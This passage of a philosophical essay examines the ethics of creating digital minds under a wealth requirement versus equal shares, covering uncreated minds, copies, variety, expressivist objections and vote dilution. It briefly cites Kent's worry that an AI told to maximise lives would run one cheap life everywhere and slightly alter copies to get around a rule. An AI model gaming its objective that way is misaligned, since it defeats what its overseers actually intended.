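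A less contrived lottery can also produce a lopsided population. Suppose society draws a name separately for each of the twelve licences, with all four people in every draw. Each person can expect three on average, but the chance that everyone gets exactly three is only a little over 2 per cent, and the chance that somebody gets at least half is about 22 per cent. Elster notes that people who are satisfied that a draw was unbiased can accept whatever pattern it produces. That is reasonable when the only question is whether the participants had equal chances, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants a varied future population, because a fair draw doesn't guarantee one.

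Georgia may have had both concerns when it distributed land by lottery in 1832. Each citizen had one chance, but orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War, heads of families and some others had two. Elster presumes that the authorities didn't want a settlement made up entirely of these favoured groups, so they improved the groups' odds instead of giving them the land. But a weighted draw only makes a mixed settlement likely. To ensure a mixed population of digital minds, a society could limit how many licences each person may win, and it would need the same limit on how many Ada may buy.

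## A mind that is designed but never run

Cal spends years designing a mind called Fay and stores the finished design on a disk. Anyone who ran it with 100 behind it would create someone with a long and happy life. Cal has only 60 and can't find the rest, so Fay is never run, and somebody wipes the disk when Cal dies.

Some people may still dislike the wealth requirement after every would-be creator has had a fair chance, because they are thinking of minds like Fay. Ada's minds get to live and Fay doesn't, apparently because Fay's designer was poor. But the name "Fay" is slightly misleading, since it is only short for "the mind that would exist if somebody ran Cal's design". It is not obvious that this describes anyone who has something to lose. The rights that Magnusson defends don't cover Fay, because they belong only to minds that somebody will actually create.

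### Whether Fay loses anything

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the best-known reason for thinking that Fay loses nothing. Shulman and Bostrom word his slogan as "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". *Better to Be Than Not to Be?* (Rabinowicz and Arrhenius, 2010) quotes Narveson's claim that nobody's happiness increases because a child is born. The child may be happy, but not *happier* for having been born, because there was no earlier state of the child to compare with. By the same reasoning, Cal's failure to run the design has not left Fay less happy than before.

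John Broome makes a similar argument. If living were better for Fay than never living, then never living would have been worse for Fay. But if Fay had never lived, there would have been no Fay for it to be worse for. So living can't be better for Fay than never living.

Rabinowicz and Arrhenius think this goes wrong at one step. If somebody does run the design, and Fay exists and is happy, then saying that existing is better for Fay relates three things: Fay, the state in which Fay exists, and the state in which Fay doesn't. States are abstract, so we can compare them even if only one is real, and Fay exists to be the third thing. It follows that never existing *is* worse for Fay than existing, but not that it *would have been* worse for Fay if Cal had left the file alone, because then there would have been no Fay. They concede that this departs a little from the way people normally talk.

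People who want to compare existing with never existing have a reason to do so. Suppose we can bring about either a future full of excellent lives or one full of hellish lives, with different people in each, and the choice makes no difference to anyone alive now. If existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, then a person-affecting view implies that neither future is better than the other, which hardly anyone could accept.

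But what could "better for Fay" mean if Fay has no level of well-being in the state where Fay doesn't exist? Rabinowicz and Arrhenius suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Fay's interests. The angel would presumably choose a happy life for Fay over no life, and no life over a wretched one. They admit that a version of this may be circular, if choosing "for Fay's sake" just means choosing what is better for Fay. It is also odd for the angel to be looking after Fay while still deciding whether Fay will exist.

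Even if the argument works, it doesn't give anyone grounds to complain about the mind on Cal's disk, a file that nobody ran. It shows only that Fay, if she exists, can be glad that she does. *Glad to be alive* (2023) likewise defends comparisons between existing and not existing for people who exist.

On a bolder view, never existing can be worse even for those who never exist. Theron Pummer's *The Worseness of Nonexistence* defends comparisons between existing and never existing, and lists R. M. Hare, and Cusbert and Greaves, among others who have done so. One way to make sense of this view is to compare lives instead of people. One life is how things would go for Fay if somebody ran the design, and the other, which we can call a blank life, is how things would go for Fay if nobody did. Both are descriptions, so we can ask which is better whether or not Fay exists. This may show that the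 comparison makes sense, but someone could accept that and still think a blank life is neither better nor worse than a happy one.

Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, criticise Ingmar Persson's argument that never existing is worse for a being than a good life. Persson reasoned that nothing is good or bad for a being who never exists. Bykvist and Campbell reply that being neutral for someone is different from having no value for them at all. A room at zero degrees is colder than a room at ten, but the number seven isn't colder than either because it has no temperature. Never existing may likewise have no value for the being, in which case it isn't worse for it than a good life.

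Persson also compared beings who never exist with a baby born without the parts of the brain that consciousness needs. He thought a conscious, happy life would have been better for such a baby, and that beings who never exist are in a similar position. Bykvist and Campbell point out that the baby is at least a real, physical thing. But they add that if each of us is essentially something with a capacity for consciousness, giving the baby a working brain would bring someone new into existence rather than benefit the body that was already there. Cal's design might seem closer to the baby than to beings who never exist, because the file is a physical pattern on a disk, but it seems that running the file would also create someone new, Fay, rather than benefit the disk.

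### The golden rule

R. M. Hare started from the people who exist. He extended the golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we would want them to treat us, to cover what we are glad that others did for us. If you are glad that your parents had you, you have a reason to do the same for someone else. Hare even held that denying a merely possible person existence can harm that person. One of Ada's minds, hearing about the wiped disk, might well think that the same could have happened to it.

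But being glad of something doesn't show that anyone owed it to you. You may be glad that your aunt taught you chess, but she wouldn't have wronged you by not teaching you. Even without the lessons, you would have existed to miss out on them, unlike a mind that is never run.

The argument also covers far too many minds, since it applies to every happy mind that anyone could design. Hardware that runs one of them can't run the others at the same time. If each had a serious complaint about never running, every policy would wrong nearly all of them, even a policy of filling every computer on Earth with happy minds. Hare could say that these complaints are only reasons to run the minds, which other reasons often outweigh. That is more believable, but it gives up the idea that Fay in particular has a grievance.

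Caspar Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, attacks the view that only an act's effects on actual people matter. Suppose Cal has another design, for a mind that would do nothing but suffer. On that view, if Cal runs the design, the sufferer exists and counts, so running it was wrong. If Cal doesn't run it, the sufferer never exists and doesn't count, so running it apparently would not have been wrong. But whether an act is wrong surely can't depend on whether Cal does it. We therefore have to consider what would happen to a mind even if that mind never exists.

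This helps Fay less than the title of Hare's paper suggests. In his summary, Hare says that sometimes what matters is what would have happened to "the person who would have been in your position". We can therefore compare Eli, whom Cal created with 60, to a better-funded mind that Cal might have created first instead. Both are possible holders of the same position. If Cal creates nobody, the position is empty, and comparing its possible holders doesn't show that somebody ought to fill it.

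### Happy lives and miserable ones

Almost everyone thinks the sufferer's pain is a reason not to run that design, but far fewer think Fay's happiness is in itself a reason to run Fay. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the asymmetry, and Shulman and Bostrom cite Johann Frick as a recent defender of it. It is hard to justify. If Fay's happiness doesn't count because Fay will never exist, then it seems the pain of a sufferer who will never exist shouldn't count either.

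McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, agrees with Narveson that nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. But, like Parfit in 2017, he thinks that coming into existence can be *good* for a person without being *better* for them, just as it can be bad for the sufferer. Someone who ran Fay would confer a real benefit, though of an unusual kind, since nobody goes without it if they don't. (Not everyone accepts this alternative: Rabenberg (2024), in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, argues for exactly what the title says.)

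McMahan distinguishes two ways such benefits might matter. They might give us a reason to create someone, or they might only offset the bad things in that person's life. They must offset at least some of the bad, because every life contains some pain. The philosopher David Benatar denies that they offset any of it, and concludes that creating people is always bad unless others benefit enough.

McMahan replies with a case in which there is only enough birth control for one of two couples. The first couple's child would live for about two years in unremitting pain. The second couple's child would live happily for at least eighty years but would suffer slightly more pain in total. If happiness can't cancel pain, we should give the birth control to the second couple. McMahan doubts that even Benatar could accept that.

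Perhaps happiness can only offset the suffering in a new life, and can't require us to create that life. This would fit what most people think about having children, that it is usually fine but never compulsory. Pummer (2024), *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, similarly suggests that the suffering in a new life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while the happiness gives us a reason that can permit us to create it but never require us to. On this view, if someone tells Cal that it is cruel to create a being who will sometimes suffer, Cal can point to Fay's happiness in reply, but nobody has to run Fay.

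McMahan thinks happiness can do more than cancel out pain. Suppose Cal has decided to run one of two designs. Both minds would be equally happy while they lived, but one would live for 80 years and the other for 60. Most people think Cal has a reason to choose the longer life. The additional twenty years contain no extra pain for their happiness to cancel, so the happiness itself must give Cal a reason. It would be strange if this happiness mattered when the alternative was a shorter life, but not when the alternative was creating nobody.

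He shows how strange this is by comparing two choices, put here in terms of designs. One creator can run a mind that would live for 80 years or a mind that would live for 60. Another creator can run a different mind that would live for 80 years, or run nobody. The two 80-year lives are equally good. Most people say that the 60-year life is worse than an 80-year life, but that running nobody is *not* worse than an 80-year life. It seems to follow that the 60-year life is worse than running nobody, even though it would be very happy.

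A defender of the asymmetry might compare the choice of design with a case of Parfit's. You can save one of a stranger's arms or both, and the sacrifice to you is equally great either way. You may refuse to save either, but if you do help, you ought to save both. McMahan answers that you always had a strong reason to save the arms, but the sacrifice outweighed it. If creating a mind is similar, there was always a reason to run Fay too, and the price of 100 may have outweighed it.

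McMahan tentatively concludes that the happiness of new people gives us some reason to create them, but a weaker reason than we would have to give the same happiness to existing people. Bykvist and Campbell also think that a good life can be a reason to create someone, even if existing isn't better for that person than never existing. Persson objected that such a reason would disappear if you ignored it, because there would be nobody it concerned. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the reason depends only on what would happen if you acted. Even after Cal's disk was wiped, it is still true that running the file would have given someone a good life.

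So there may well have been a reason to run Fay. But a reason to do something for someone is not necessarily a duty owed to them, and it is hard to see how society could have owed Fay anything if Fay was never there.

Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the total view, which counts Fay's happiness as much as the same amount of happiness for Ben. On this view, wiping the disk is a loss unless the 100 did as much good elsewhere. The loss has no victim, but that troubles utilitarians less than it troubles most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical utilitarians would quickly give up the person-affecting view. The losses could be enormous because digital minds may get far more well-being from each unit of resources than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on many views that value new happy lives, failing to create such minds would drastically reduce the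 value of the future.

But on the total view, it doesn't matter whether the happiness is Fay's. If one of Ada's designs would be just as happy as Fay on the same hardware, it makes no difference which of the two somebody runs.

### Eight uncreated minds on each side

Even if minds that nobody ever creates have claims to exist, those claims wouldn't help a society choose between the two rules in the original example.

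Under the wealth requirement, Fay and seven other minds who would exist under equal shares are never created. Under equal shares, eight minds that Ada would otherwise have created are never created. All sixteen would have equally good lives. If each uncreated mind has a claim of strength *c*, then each rule leaves claims worth 8*c* unmet, so the rules are equal in this respect whatever the value of *c*. This is the symmetry argument. It doesn't show that uncreated minds have claims, because the totals would also match for anything else assigned equally to each mind, even something imaginary.

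Fay's claim doesn't seem stronger just because it goes unmet for a bad reason, namely Cal's poverty. The airline wronged Smith by turning him away because of his race, but Smith existed and could be insulted. Fay was never created, so if the wealth requirement insults anyone, it insults Cal. Fay's claim isn't stronger because Fay never had a chance, either, since under equal shares Ada's fourth mind never has one.

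The claims of uncreated minds would matter if the wealth requirement reduced the total number of minds. Suppose Ada wants to create only three. Under the wealth requirement, she creates three and Ben creates one, for a total of four. Equal shares would produce the same four minds and eight more, so only the wealth requirement excludes minds that the other rule would create.

The bonds for the extra minds cost 800, which the four existing people could otherwise keep. Suppose that keeping the money would give those four people 40 more units of well-being in total, even after allowing for the pleasure that Ben, Cal and Dee would take in their new minds. Suppose also that each of the eight lives would contain 20 units, for a total of 160. The answer then depends on how much the happiness of new people counts.

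| Weight given to new people's happiness | Value of the eight lives | Cost to existing people | Better rule on this calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (the total view) | 160 | 40 | Equal shares |
| One half | 80 | 40 | Equal shares |
| One quarter | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| One tenth | 16 | 40 | Wealth requirement |
| None (Narveson) | 0 | 40 | Wealth requirement |

McMahan uses one half as an illustration but doesn't commit to a figure. The table also leaves out fairness to Cal, which could make equal shares the better choice whatever the weight.

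In other circumstances, claims like these would count against equal shares. Suppose Ada wants eleven minds, Cal and Dee want none, and nobody may pass on an unused share. Equal shares would then produce six minds, three of Ada's and three of Ben's. The wealth requirement would still produce twelve, so anyone who spoke for the uncreated minds would have to side with Ada.

More generally, these claims support whichever rule creates the most good lives. If Ada alone could afford to create thousands of happy minds, the claims would support letting her do it. They are therefore a poor basis for objecting to the power of wealth. Even in the case where they favour equal shares, Ada could satisfy them by running Cal's designs as well as her own. Fay would gain as much as if Cal had the money, but Cal would still be unable to create anyone.

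### Designs, stored minds and copies

So far, Fay has been much like a child who is never conceived. But a design can stay on a disk for centuries, and a disk might also hold a mind that has already lived.

Freezing sperm, eggs or embryos is a partial equivalent in human reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would allow Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl, at least in theory, to have the same child many years later. In practice, a change in how she conceived would very probably give her a different child. A stored program like Eli's largely avoids that problem.

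Because of this, a kind of case that McMahan thinks is rare among humans becomes common. Suppose you can create a particular person who will live for 80 years, create the same person with only 60 years to live, or create nobody. On McMahan's view, neither life is better for that person than never existing, but the shorter life is worse for them than the longer one. Someone who ran Fay on cheap hardware when better hardware was available could therefore make Fay worse off in the ordinary way. But Fay has this complaint only if somebody runs the design. Keeping the disk safe preserves an opportunity to create Fay, but the disk doesn't contain a person waiting to be created.

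A stored mind that has already run is different from one that never has. Suppose Dee created a mind called Gus before the bond became law. Gus ran for five years, made friends, and was halfway through writing a history of bridges when Dee ran short of money and paused the program. The law now requires a bond of 100 before anyone restarts a mind, and Dee has only 60.

Gus has already existed, whichever rule society adopts now, and would be better off running than staying on the disk forever. So the law harms Gus if it prevents a restart, much as we would harm a patient by never waking them from an anaesthetic. Even Narveson's slogan supports restarting Gus, because that would make someone happy who has already been alive.

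That doesn't settle who should pay. But a bond is supposed to stop people from creating minds they can't support, and Dee has already created Gus. Society could reasonably waive the bond for restarts or add the missing 40.

A waiver would tempt people to cheat. Cal could run Fay for one second, pause the program, and then apply to restart a stored mind. It would be odd if that one second gave Fay as strong a claim as Gus has after five years. It would also be odd if a serious loss became possible at some precise moment during start-up, as the program loaded its memories and began to perceive things.

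One response is that a mind nobody has ever run can lose just as much. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"* describes and replies to Pummer's argument that failing to create people can be as bad as cutting short the lives of people who exist. Another response is that the loss starts from nothing and grows as a mind acquires friends and projects. That seems more plausible in Gus's case, since pausing Gus interrupted a good deal. But the loss might grow very quickly in a mind that starts life as an adult. If Cal had designed Fay with a strong ambition to write about bridges, Fay might have something to lose almost at once.

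Minds like this could be common. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and replace them with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. Huge numbers of minds could then be mature from the start and able to live for a long time, but die young unless someone subsidises them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that these minds might have an especially strong claim to the resources they need to live longer. If a society has 100 to spare, it could restart Gus or run Fay. On the total view, these options are equally good if both minds would be equally happy from then on, unless death is bad in itself. On most other views, Gus would come first.

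Suppose Gus is running again and wants to run a second copy. If an exact copy would be a new person, and not just Gus running twice, then a copy that is never made is in Fay's position, and only Gus might be disappointed.

If the copy would just be more of Gus, refusing to allow it denies something to a mind that exists, though perhaps not very much. Gus might gain more from a faster computer. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind with more hardware could fit more experience into each year, and that even a person-affecting view can count this as a benefit, because an existing mind gets it. At double speed, Gus could finish the book and learn to sail, and would remember doing both. With two copies, one might finish the book while the other learned to sail, but neither would remember what the other had done. If both copies spent the year doing the same things, it is hard to see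 what Gus would gain from the second one.

The symmetry argument also depends on whether a copy is a new person. Suppose all of Ada's minds are exact copies of Ada. If each is a new person, there are still eight uncreated minds on each side. But if they are all just Ada running many times over, the wealth requirement creates only one new individual, Ben's, while equal shares creates nine, three each for Ben, Cal and Dee. The claims of uncreated minds, if they have any, would then favour equal shares. The only opposing claim would be Ada's interest in having more life, when she already has plenty.

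These distinctions would be hard to apply, because a file's contents don't show whether anybody has run it. Cal might write a file from scratch that happened to match Gus's exactly, including five years of "memories" that Cal made up. If somebody ran both files, Shulman and Bostrom's principle about origins would give the two minds the same moral status. But while both files are on the disk, only Gus's holds a mind that has already lived. If an exact copy can carry on Gus's life, Cal's file would also be a backup, and Gus would lose nothing if only one of the files were wiped. A law that protected stored minds but not unused designs would therefore need a record of which files somebody had run.

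## Eight minds created in place of eight others

If uncreated minds give us no reason to prefer one of the two rules, perhaps the created ones do. Under the wealth requirement, eleven of the twelve new minds come from Ada. Many people would call that the wrong population, even if they objected to none of the minds in it.

Four of the twelve minds exist under either rule, so the objection has to be about Ada's other eight and the eight that Ben, Cal and Dee would have created instead. Parfit calls this a mixed same-number case, because both outcomes contain the same number of people and some of the same people. All sixteen lives would be equally good. Ada's eight can't say that the wealth requirement made them worse off, since under equal shares they would never have existed.

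Parfit had a principle for cases with no victim, which he called the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. According to Q, if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, it would be worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This explains why the fourteen-year-old girl should wait. But Q doesn't imply that creating Ada's eight is worse, because they are no worse off than the other eight would have been.

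One of the two populations could still be better than the other. Q identifies one kind of difference that makes an outcome worse, but there may be others. Larry Temkin, a pluralist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that fairness, equality and human flourishing count as well as the amount of well-being. So someone who dislikes Ada's population could still be right, but they need a reason other than how well the new minds' lives go.

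### Too many of the same mind

Ada's minds may be too much alike. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, tests whether that would matter with a thought experiment in which Alice, Bob and some others are 21 and terminally ill. There is just enough time to scan their brains, and each of them could then live out a full life as software. We can run many different people once each or run Alice the same number of times. All the lives would be equally good, and every run of Alice would be identical. The computers are sealed off, so nobody outside sees these lives and no Alice learns about the others.

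Kent distinguishes *replication futility*, the view that running Alice again adds nothing to the value of the universe, from *replication inferiority*, the view that running her again is less valuable than running someone new. He finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. But he admits that the usual explanation for diminishing value doesn't work here. An eleventh orange is less welcome because you have already eaten ten, whereas nobody has grown tired of Alices. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one.

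The disagreement could greatly change how we compare the two rules. Suppose each creator runs a single design over and over, and a life is worth 20 the first time anyone lives it.

| Value of repeated lives | Total under the wealth requirement | Total under equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 240 | 240 |
| Each worth half as much as the one before | About 60 | 140 |
| Nothing | 40 | 80 |

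These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Even if Ada makes eleven copies of one mind, they will meet different people and soon have different lives. She might instead design eleven minds with almost nothing in common, while Ben, Cal and Dee all download the same popular model. Equal shares would then produce the more uniform population. Someone who cares about variety should want a rule about designs, and shouldn't mind if Ada creates all eleven minds so long as they are different enough.

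Such a rule would need a way to measure difference. Kent argues that a copy who sees one shade of red slightly differently can't be worth much more than an exact copy, so the value of an extra life should rise gradually as it becomes less like the others. Applying the same measure to people who already exist would be dangerous. He quotes a song about doctors and lawyers who "all look just the same" and suggests it may be wise to treat any two people now alive as infinitely different.

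It is safer to use variety only in deciding whom to create, because once Ada's eleven copies exist, each has a life to lose, and Bostrom and Shulman's principles would give them all the same moral status. If repeated lives were worth nothing even after they began, deleting ten of the copies might seem to be no loss.

Nobody has a complaint just because the population lacks variety, since an eleventh copy can't ask to have been a different mind. Having ten others like it may still be bad for a copy in practice. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on one copy to find its psychological weaknesses and then exploit them in the whole "copy clan".

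Kent also suggests that it may offend "cosmic justice" to give Alice many lives and nobody else any. In his example, Bob already exists and is dying, so if we run Alice a second time and don't run Bob, he loses the rest of his life. The injustice is therefore to Bob rather than a fault in the population as a whole. If Bob were only a design that nobody had run, it would be much harder to find an injustice. Similarly, if a copy lets someone live on after death, Ada has eleven chances of living on and Cal has none, so Cal is the one who can complain.

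The best argument for valuing variety for its own sake may come from imagining a world run without regard for it. Copying one brain scan is likely to be cheaper than scanning many people. Kent worries that an AI told to create as many human lives as possible would find the life that needed the fewest resources and run it everywhere. If we told it that identical lives don't count, it would make a tiny change to each one. Everyone in that future might be happy, but something would still seem to be missing. This reason to want variety is impersonal, and it is much weaker when the choice is between eleven minds from one creator and three from each of four.

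### What the rule implies about Cal

A rule about who may have offspring can also insult the people it excludes. Disability advocates have made a similar point, known as the expressivist objection, about testing embryos and fetuses to avoid having disabled children. *Hostile environments?*, an article on Down's syndrome and genetic screening, quotes the philosopher Susan Wendell's view that widespread selective abortion sends disabled people the message that "we do not want any more like you". Cal and Dee might take the wealth requirement the same way, and so might Gus, the mind Dee created before there was a bond.

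Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, points out that the objection needs two claims: that the testing expresses a negative judgement about existing people, and that expressing it wrongs them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan attacks the first claim. He thinks a decision expresses a judgement only if nobody could be motivated to make it, or could rationally make it, without accepting the judgement. A couple might choose a test only because they doubt they could cope. Similarly, someone might vote for a bond because new minds need money, without thinking less of the poor.

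Campbell and Stramondo (2023), in *Expressed Ableism*, consider three things that "sending a message" could mean, and find problems with each. Few people select against a disability to insult anyone. If the choice only reveals contempt, the main problem is the contempt, and learning of it can be useful. They also doubt that the choice has a fixed social meaning, as a rude gesture might. They prefer two simpler objections: some of these choices hurt disabled people who see contempt in them, and people sometimes choose out of contempt.

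Their opening example is closer to Cal's situation than embryo testing is. Rebecca Cokley, a disability rights advocate with dwarfism, was giving birth to her second child when the anaesthesiologist suggested to her obstetrician, without asking Cokley, that they tie her tubes. She took this as one doctor telling another that she shouldn't have any more children.

Magnusson thinks the expressivist objection is stronger against governments than against parents, because a state owes all its citizens equal concern and respect. He draws on the legal theorists Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who argue that a law can be demeaning whatever its authors intended and even if it leaves nobody materially worse off. Racially segregated washrooms would have been an insult even if both sets had been equally good. *Expecting Equality* (2022) also finds the harmful message in state policy, particularly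 when the state allows screening for less severe conditions.

A state can answer the objection if it has a good enough reason for its policy. Magnusson accepts that preventing Tay-Sachs disease, which can cause a child immense suffering and an early death, may be such a reason. Dwarfism is different, because many of its disadvantages come from stigma and a lack of accommodation. If a state paid for tests to prevent births of children with dwarfism, people living with the condition could reasonably conclude that the state thought society would be better without them.

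The wealth requirement is somewhere in between. The state has a good reason to want money behind every mind, but this isn't a reason to prefer Ada's eight, since the other eight would live just as well with the same bonds. If other people could easily provide the money Cal's minds lack and the state won't ask them to, Cal may reasonably suspect that the state doesn't care whether people like him have successors. But equal shares would cost Ada about 994 under a flat tax, and a state that hesitates to take that much from her need not be looking down on Cal.

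So Cal may have a complaint, but it is about his own standing, not the twelve minds. It would be just as strong if he had never wanted to create a mind, like the complaint of the renter who can't swim. It would disappear if the same twelve minds came about through trades between equally rich people.

### Minds made to serve Ada

Ada's minds might have a complaint of their own if she creates them to run her businesses and carry on her feuds. Their lives could be as good as anyone else's, but people can be wronged without being made worse off, as Smith was when the airline turned him away.

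The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who sign a contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and sell it to him at birth as a slave for $50,000. The child would not have existed without the contract, and its life is worth living, but most people find what the couple did outrageous. Some philosophers explain this reaction by saying that everyone has a right not to be born a slave.

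Hurley and Weinberg give a more general explanation. You wrong someone if you violate their moral claims on you, and so treat them as a "mere means", even if you could foresee that they would benefit overall. It is enough that you discount their claims while pursuing something else, whether or not the violation is part of your plan.

On this account, it matters less why Ada created her minds than whether she takes their claims seriously. Many parents have wanted a child to help on the farm or inherit the family business, and have loved the child too. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives. They do think nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it, and that even consent may not be enough, because a designer can engineer it. If Ada's minds enjoy running her businesses and can leave whenever they like, they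 have little to complain about. But if she has made sure they could never want to leave, it is harder to be confident that their contentment is enough.

When this complaint is justified, it belongs to the new minds. But it isn't an objection to the population, because a mind that Ada treated as a tool would have the same complaint even if she had created no others, and Cal could treat his first mind just as badly.

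If Ada is the only one who behaves like this, the wealth requirement leads to eleven wronged minds, while equal shares lead to three. That is a reason to prefer equal shares, but an impersonal one, since the other eight would gain nothing by never existing. Those eight can, however, ask Ada, or the state if she refuses, to treat them better.

### Successors who share a group's ways

People often hope that some of those who come after them will share their way of life. Magnusson notes that many Deaf people see deafness as a cultural identity that adds meaning to their lives, and that the organisation Little People of America prefers to regard dwarfism as a form of diversity. Suppose Cal and Dee are the last speakers of a language and would teach it to any mind they created. Equal shares would produce six new speakers, while the wealth requirement would produce none.

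Cal and Dee already exist, and losing their language might matter to them more than almost anything else. Bostrom and Shulman give some weight to interests like this. They warn that, without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and electorates. They think we should prefer to create minds whose preferences, taken together, don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. But Ada's minds could meet this standard without knowing Cal's language, provided they were happy for others to speak it and didn't vote to suppress it.

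It is hard to see why anyone would owe Cal and Dee successors. Had they raised children who preferred another language, those children wouldn't have wronged them. Ada may also want successors who share *her* ways. And a group's culture doesn't have to depend on its own offspring. On Martha's Vineyard in the late nineteenth century, about one baby in 155 was born deaf, and Magnusson reports that hearing people there widely knew and used sign language. Ada's minds could learn Cal's language too.

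Cal has a better complaint if the state is partly responsible for the loss. Perhaps he can't afford a bond because an earlier government took his community's land. But then he is complaining about how society has treated him and his community, and the language shows how much was at stake.

Now suppose that Cal and Dee died long ago and nobody remembers the language. No one is left to miss it, but we may still think the world is worse without it. If so, our reason is again the impersonal value of variety. That value is also the only reason left to object if Ada treats all her minds well and everyone else had a fair chance to create minds but preferred to do something else. People could still regret that eleven of the twelve minds were Ada's, but they would struggle to name anyone whom she or the rule had wronged.

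### If Ada's minds were slightly worse off

Suppose Ada's minds all inherit her gloomy temperament. Each of their lives contains 18 units of well-being, whereas the minds that Ben, Cal and Dee would have created would have had 20 each. Q now counts against the wealth requirement, because Ada's eight are worse off than the eight who would otherwise have lived.

Her eight still have lives worth living and can't complain that the rule made them worse off. They could agree that equal shares would have been better. Parfit thought that if he were the fourteen-year-old girl's son, he could accept that it would have been better if his mother had waited, without having to think that his existence was bad or that she ought to regret having him.

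To test whether it matters that there is no victim, Parfit imagined two medical programmes, with only enough money for one. The first would treat pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise disable their children. The second would find women with a different condition and advise them to wait two months before conceiving, by which time it would have gone. Each year, the first would prevent disability in 1,000 children, and the second would lead to the birth of 1,000 children without the disability in place of 1,000 *different* children with it. Only cancelling the first would be worse for particular children. Parfit nevertheless thought the programmes were equally worthwhile, and called this the No-Difference View.

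Ada's society could face a similar choice between giving her eight minds a more cheerful temperament, which would raise them from 18 to 20, and creating the other eight at 20. On the No-Difference View, these options would be equally good if they cost the same. Someone who rejects that view can still accept Q, but may think it matters more to help minds who will exist anyway.

In practice, it may be unclear whether Q applies. Parfit thought that we can only roughly compare how well off people are, so two people might not be exactly equally well off even though neither is worse off than the other. This might be true of a gloomy mind with close friends and a cheerful one with few. If the difference between Ada's minds and the others were like this, Q would again not apply.

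Q also doesn't cover cases where the numbers differ. Ada could afford thirteen minds, and if she created them all and Ben created one, there would be fourteen. The table leaves out the well-being of the four existing people.

| Rule | New minds | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 12 | 234 | 19.5 |
| Wealth requirement, Ada creates eleven | 12 | 218 | 18.2 |
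| Wealth requirement, Ada creates thirteen | 14 | 254 | 18.1 |

Equal shares does better on both total and average when there are twelve minds under each rule, but only on average when there are fourteen under the wealth requirement. Under a later principle of Parfit's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. If creating someone can benefit them, the two parts of this principle favor the same rule when Ada creates eleven minds and different rules when she creates thirteen.

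None of this depends on Ada being rich. If Cal's, Dee's and Ben's minds were the gloomy ones, Q would favour the wealth requirement.

Using Q to limit Ada could also raise the expressivist objection again, this time on behalf of gloomy minds. Ada and three of her minds exist under either rule. If the state said that it preferred equal shares because minds like theirs are less happy, they might well take this to mean that it didn't want more minds like them. Magnusson thinks this sort of complaint carries more weight when the disadvantage is minor. A difference of two units is therefore a weak reason to prefer the other eight minds, and the state might not be able to give it without insulting some of its citizens.

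## Copies who vote

Once Ada's eleven minds can vote, they affect people who would exist under either rule. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would have to change, or elections might go to whoever was willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones". One change they suggest is requiring people who duplicate themselves to share their vote with the copies.

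Ben, Cal and Dee might therefore complain of vote dilution, which happens when existing voters lose political weight because others join the electorate or count for more than before. This complaint would come from people who already exist, unlike complaints made on behalf of uncreated minds.

### Three-quarters of the votes

Before anyone creates a mind, Ada, Ben, Cal and Dee each have one vote, or 25 per cent of the total. If all twelve new minds are adults and each gets a vote, there are sixteen votes and Cal's share falls to 6.25 per cent. It falls by the same amount under the wealth requirement as under equal shares, so Cal can't object to the wealth requirement just because his share has shrunk.

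He can object to the size of Ada's voting bloc, meaning Ada together with the copies who reliably vote as she does.

| Bloc | Before any new minds | Wealth requirement | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 1 of 4 (25%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Ben's | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Cal's | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 16 (6.25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Dee's | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 16 (6.25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

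If a proposal needs more than half the votes, a bloc with 75 per cent of them controls the result as fully as a bloc with 100 per cent. A common measure of a voter's power is how often their vote would change the result if everyone else were equally likely to vote yes or no. Among the original four, a proposal needs three votes, so Cal decides the result whenever exactly two of the others are in favour, which happens three times in eight. Under equal shares, his bloc decides the result equally often, because it does so whenever exactly two of the other three blocs are in favour. Under the wealth requirement, Cal never decides the result.

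Ada needs only four of the eleven copies to control the vote, at a cost of 400. Ben, Ben's mind, Cal and Dee have four votes between them, and Ada and her copies would have five. If the constitution required a two-thirds majority, she would need seven copies, at a cost of 700. For a three-quarters majority she would need all eleven, which she could still afford. Requiring larger majorities makes control more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

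Ada could then use her votes to protect her position. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large enough majority of digital minds could control the property system and payments such as a basic income. Ada's bloc could also raise the bond to 200, so that nobody who started with Ben's 150 could create a mind.

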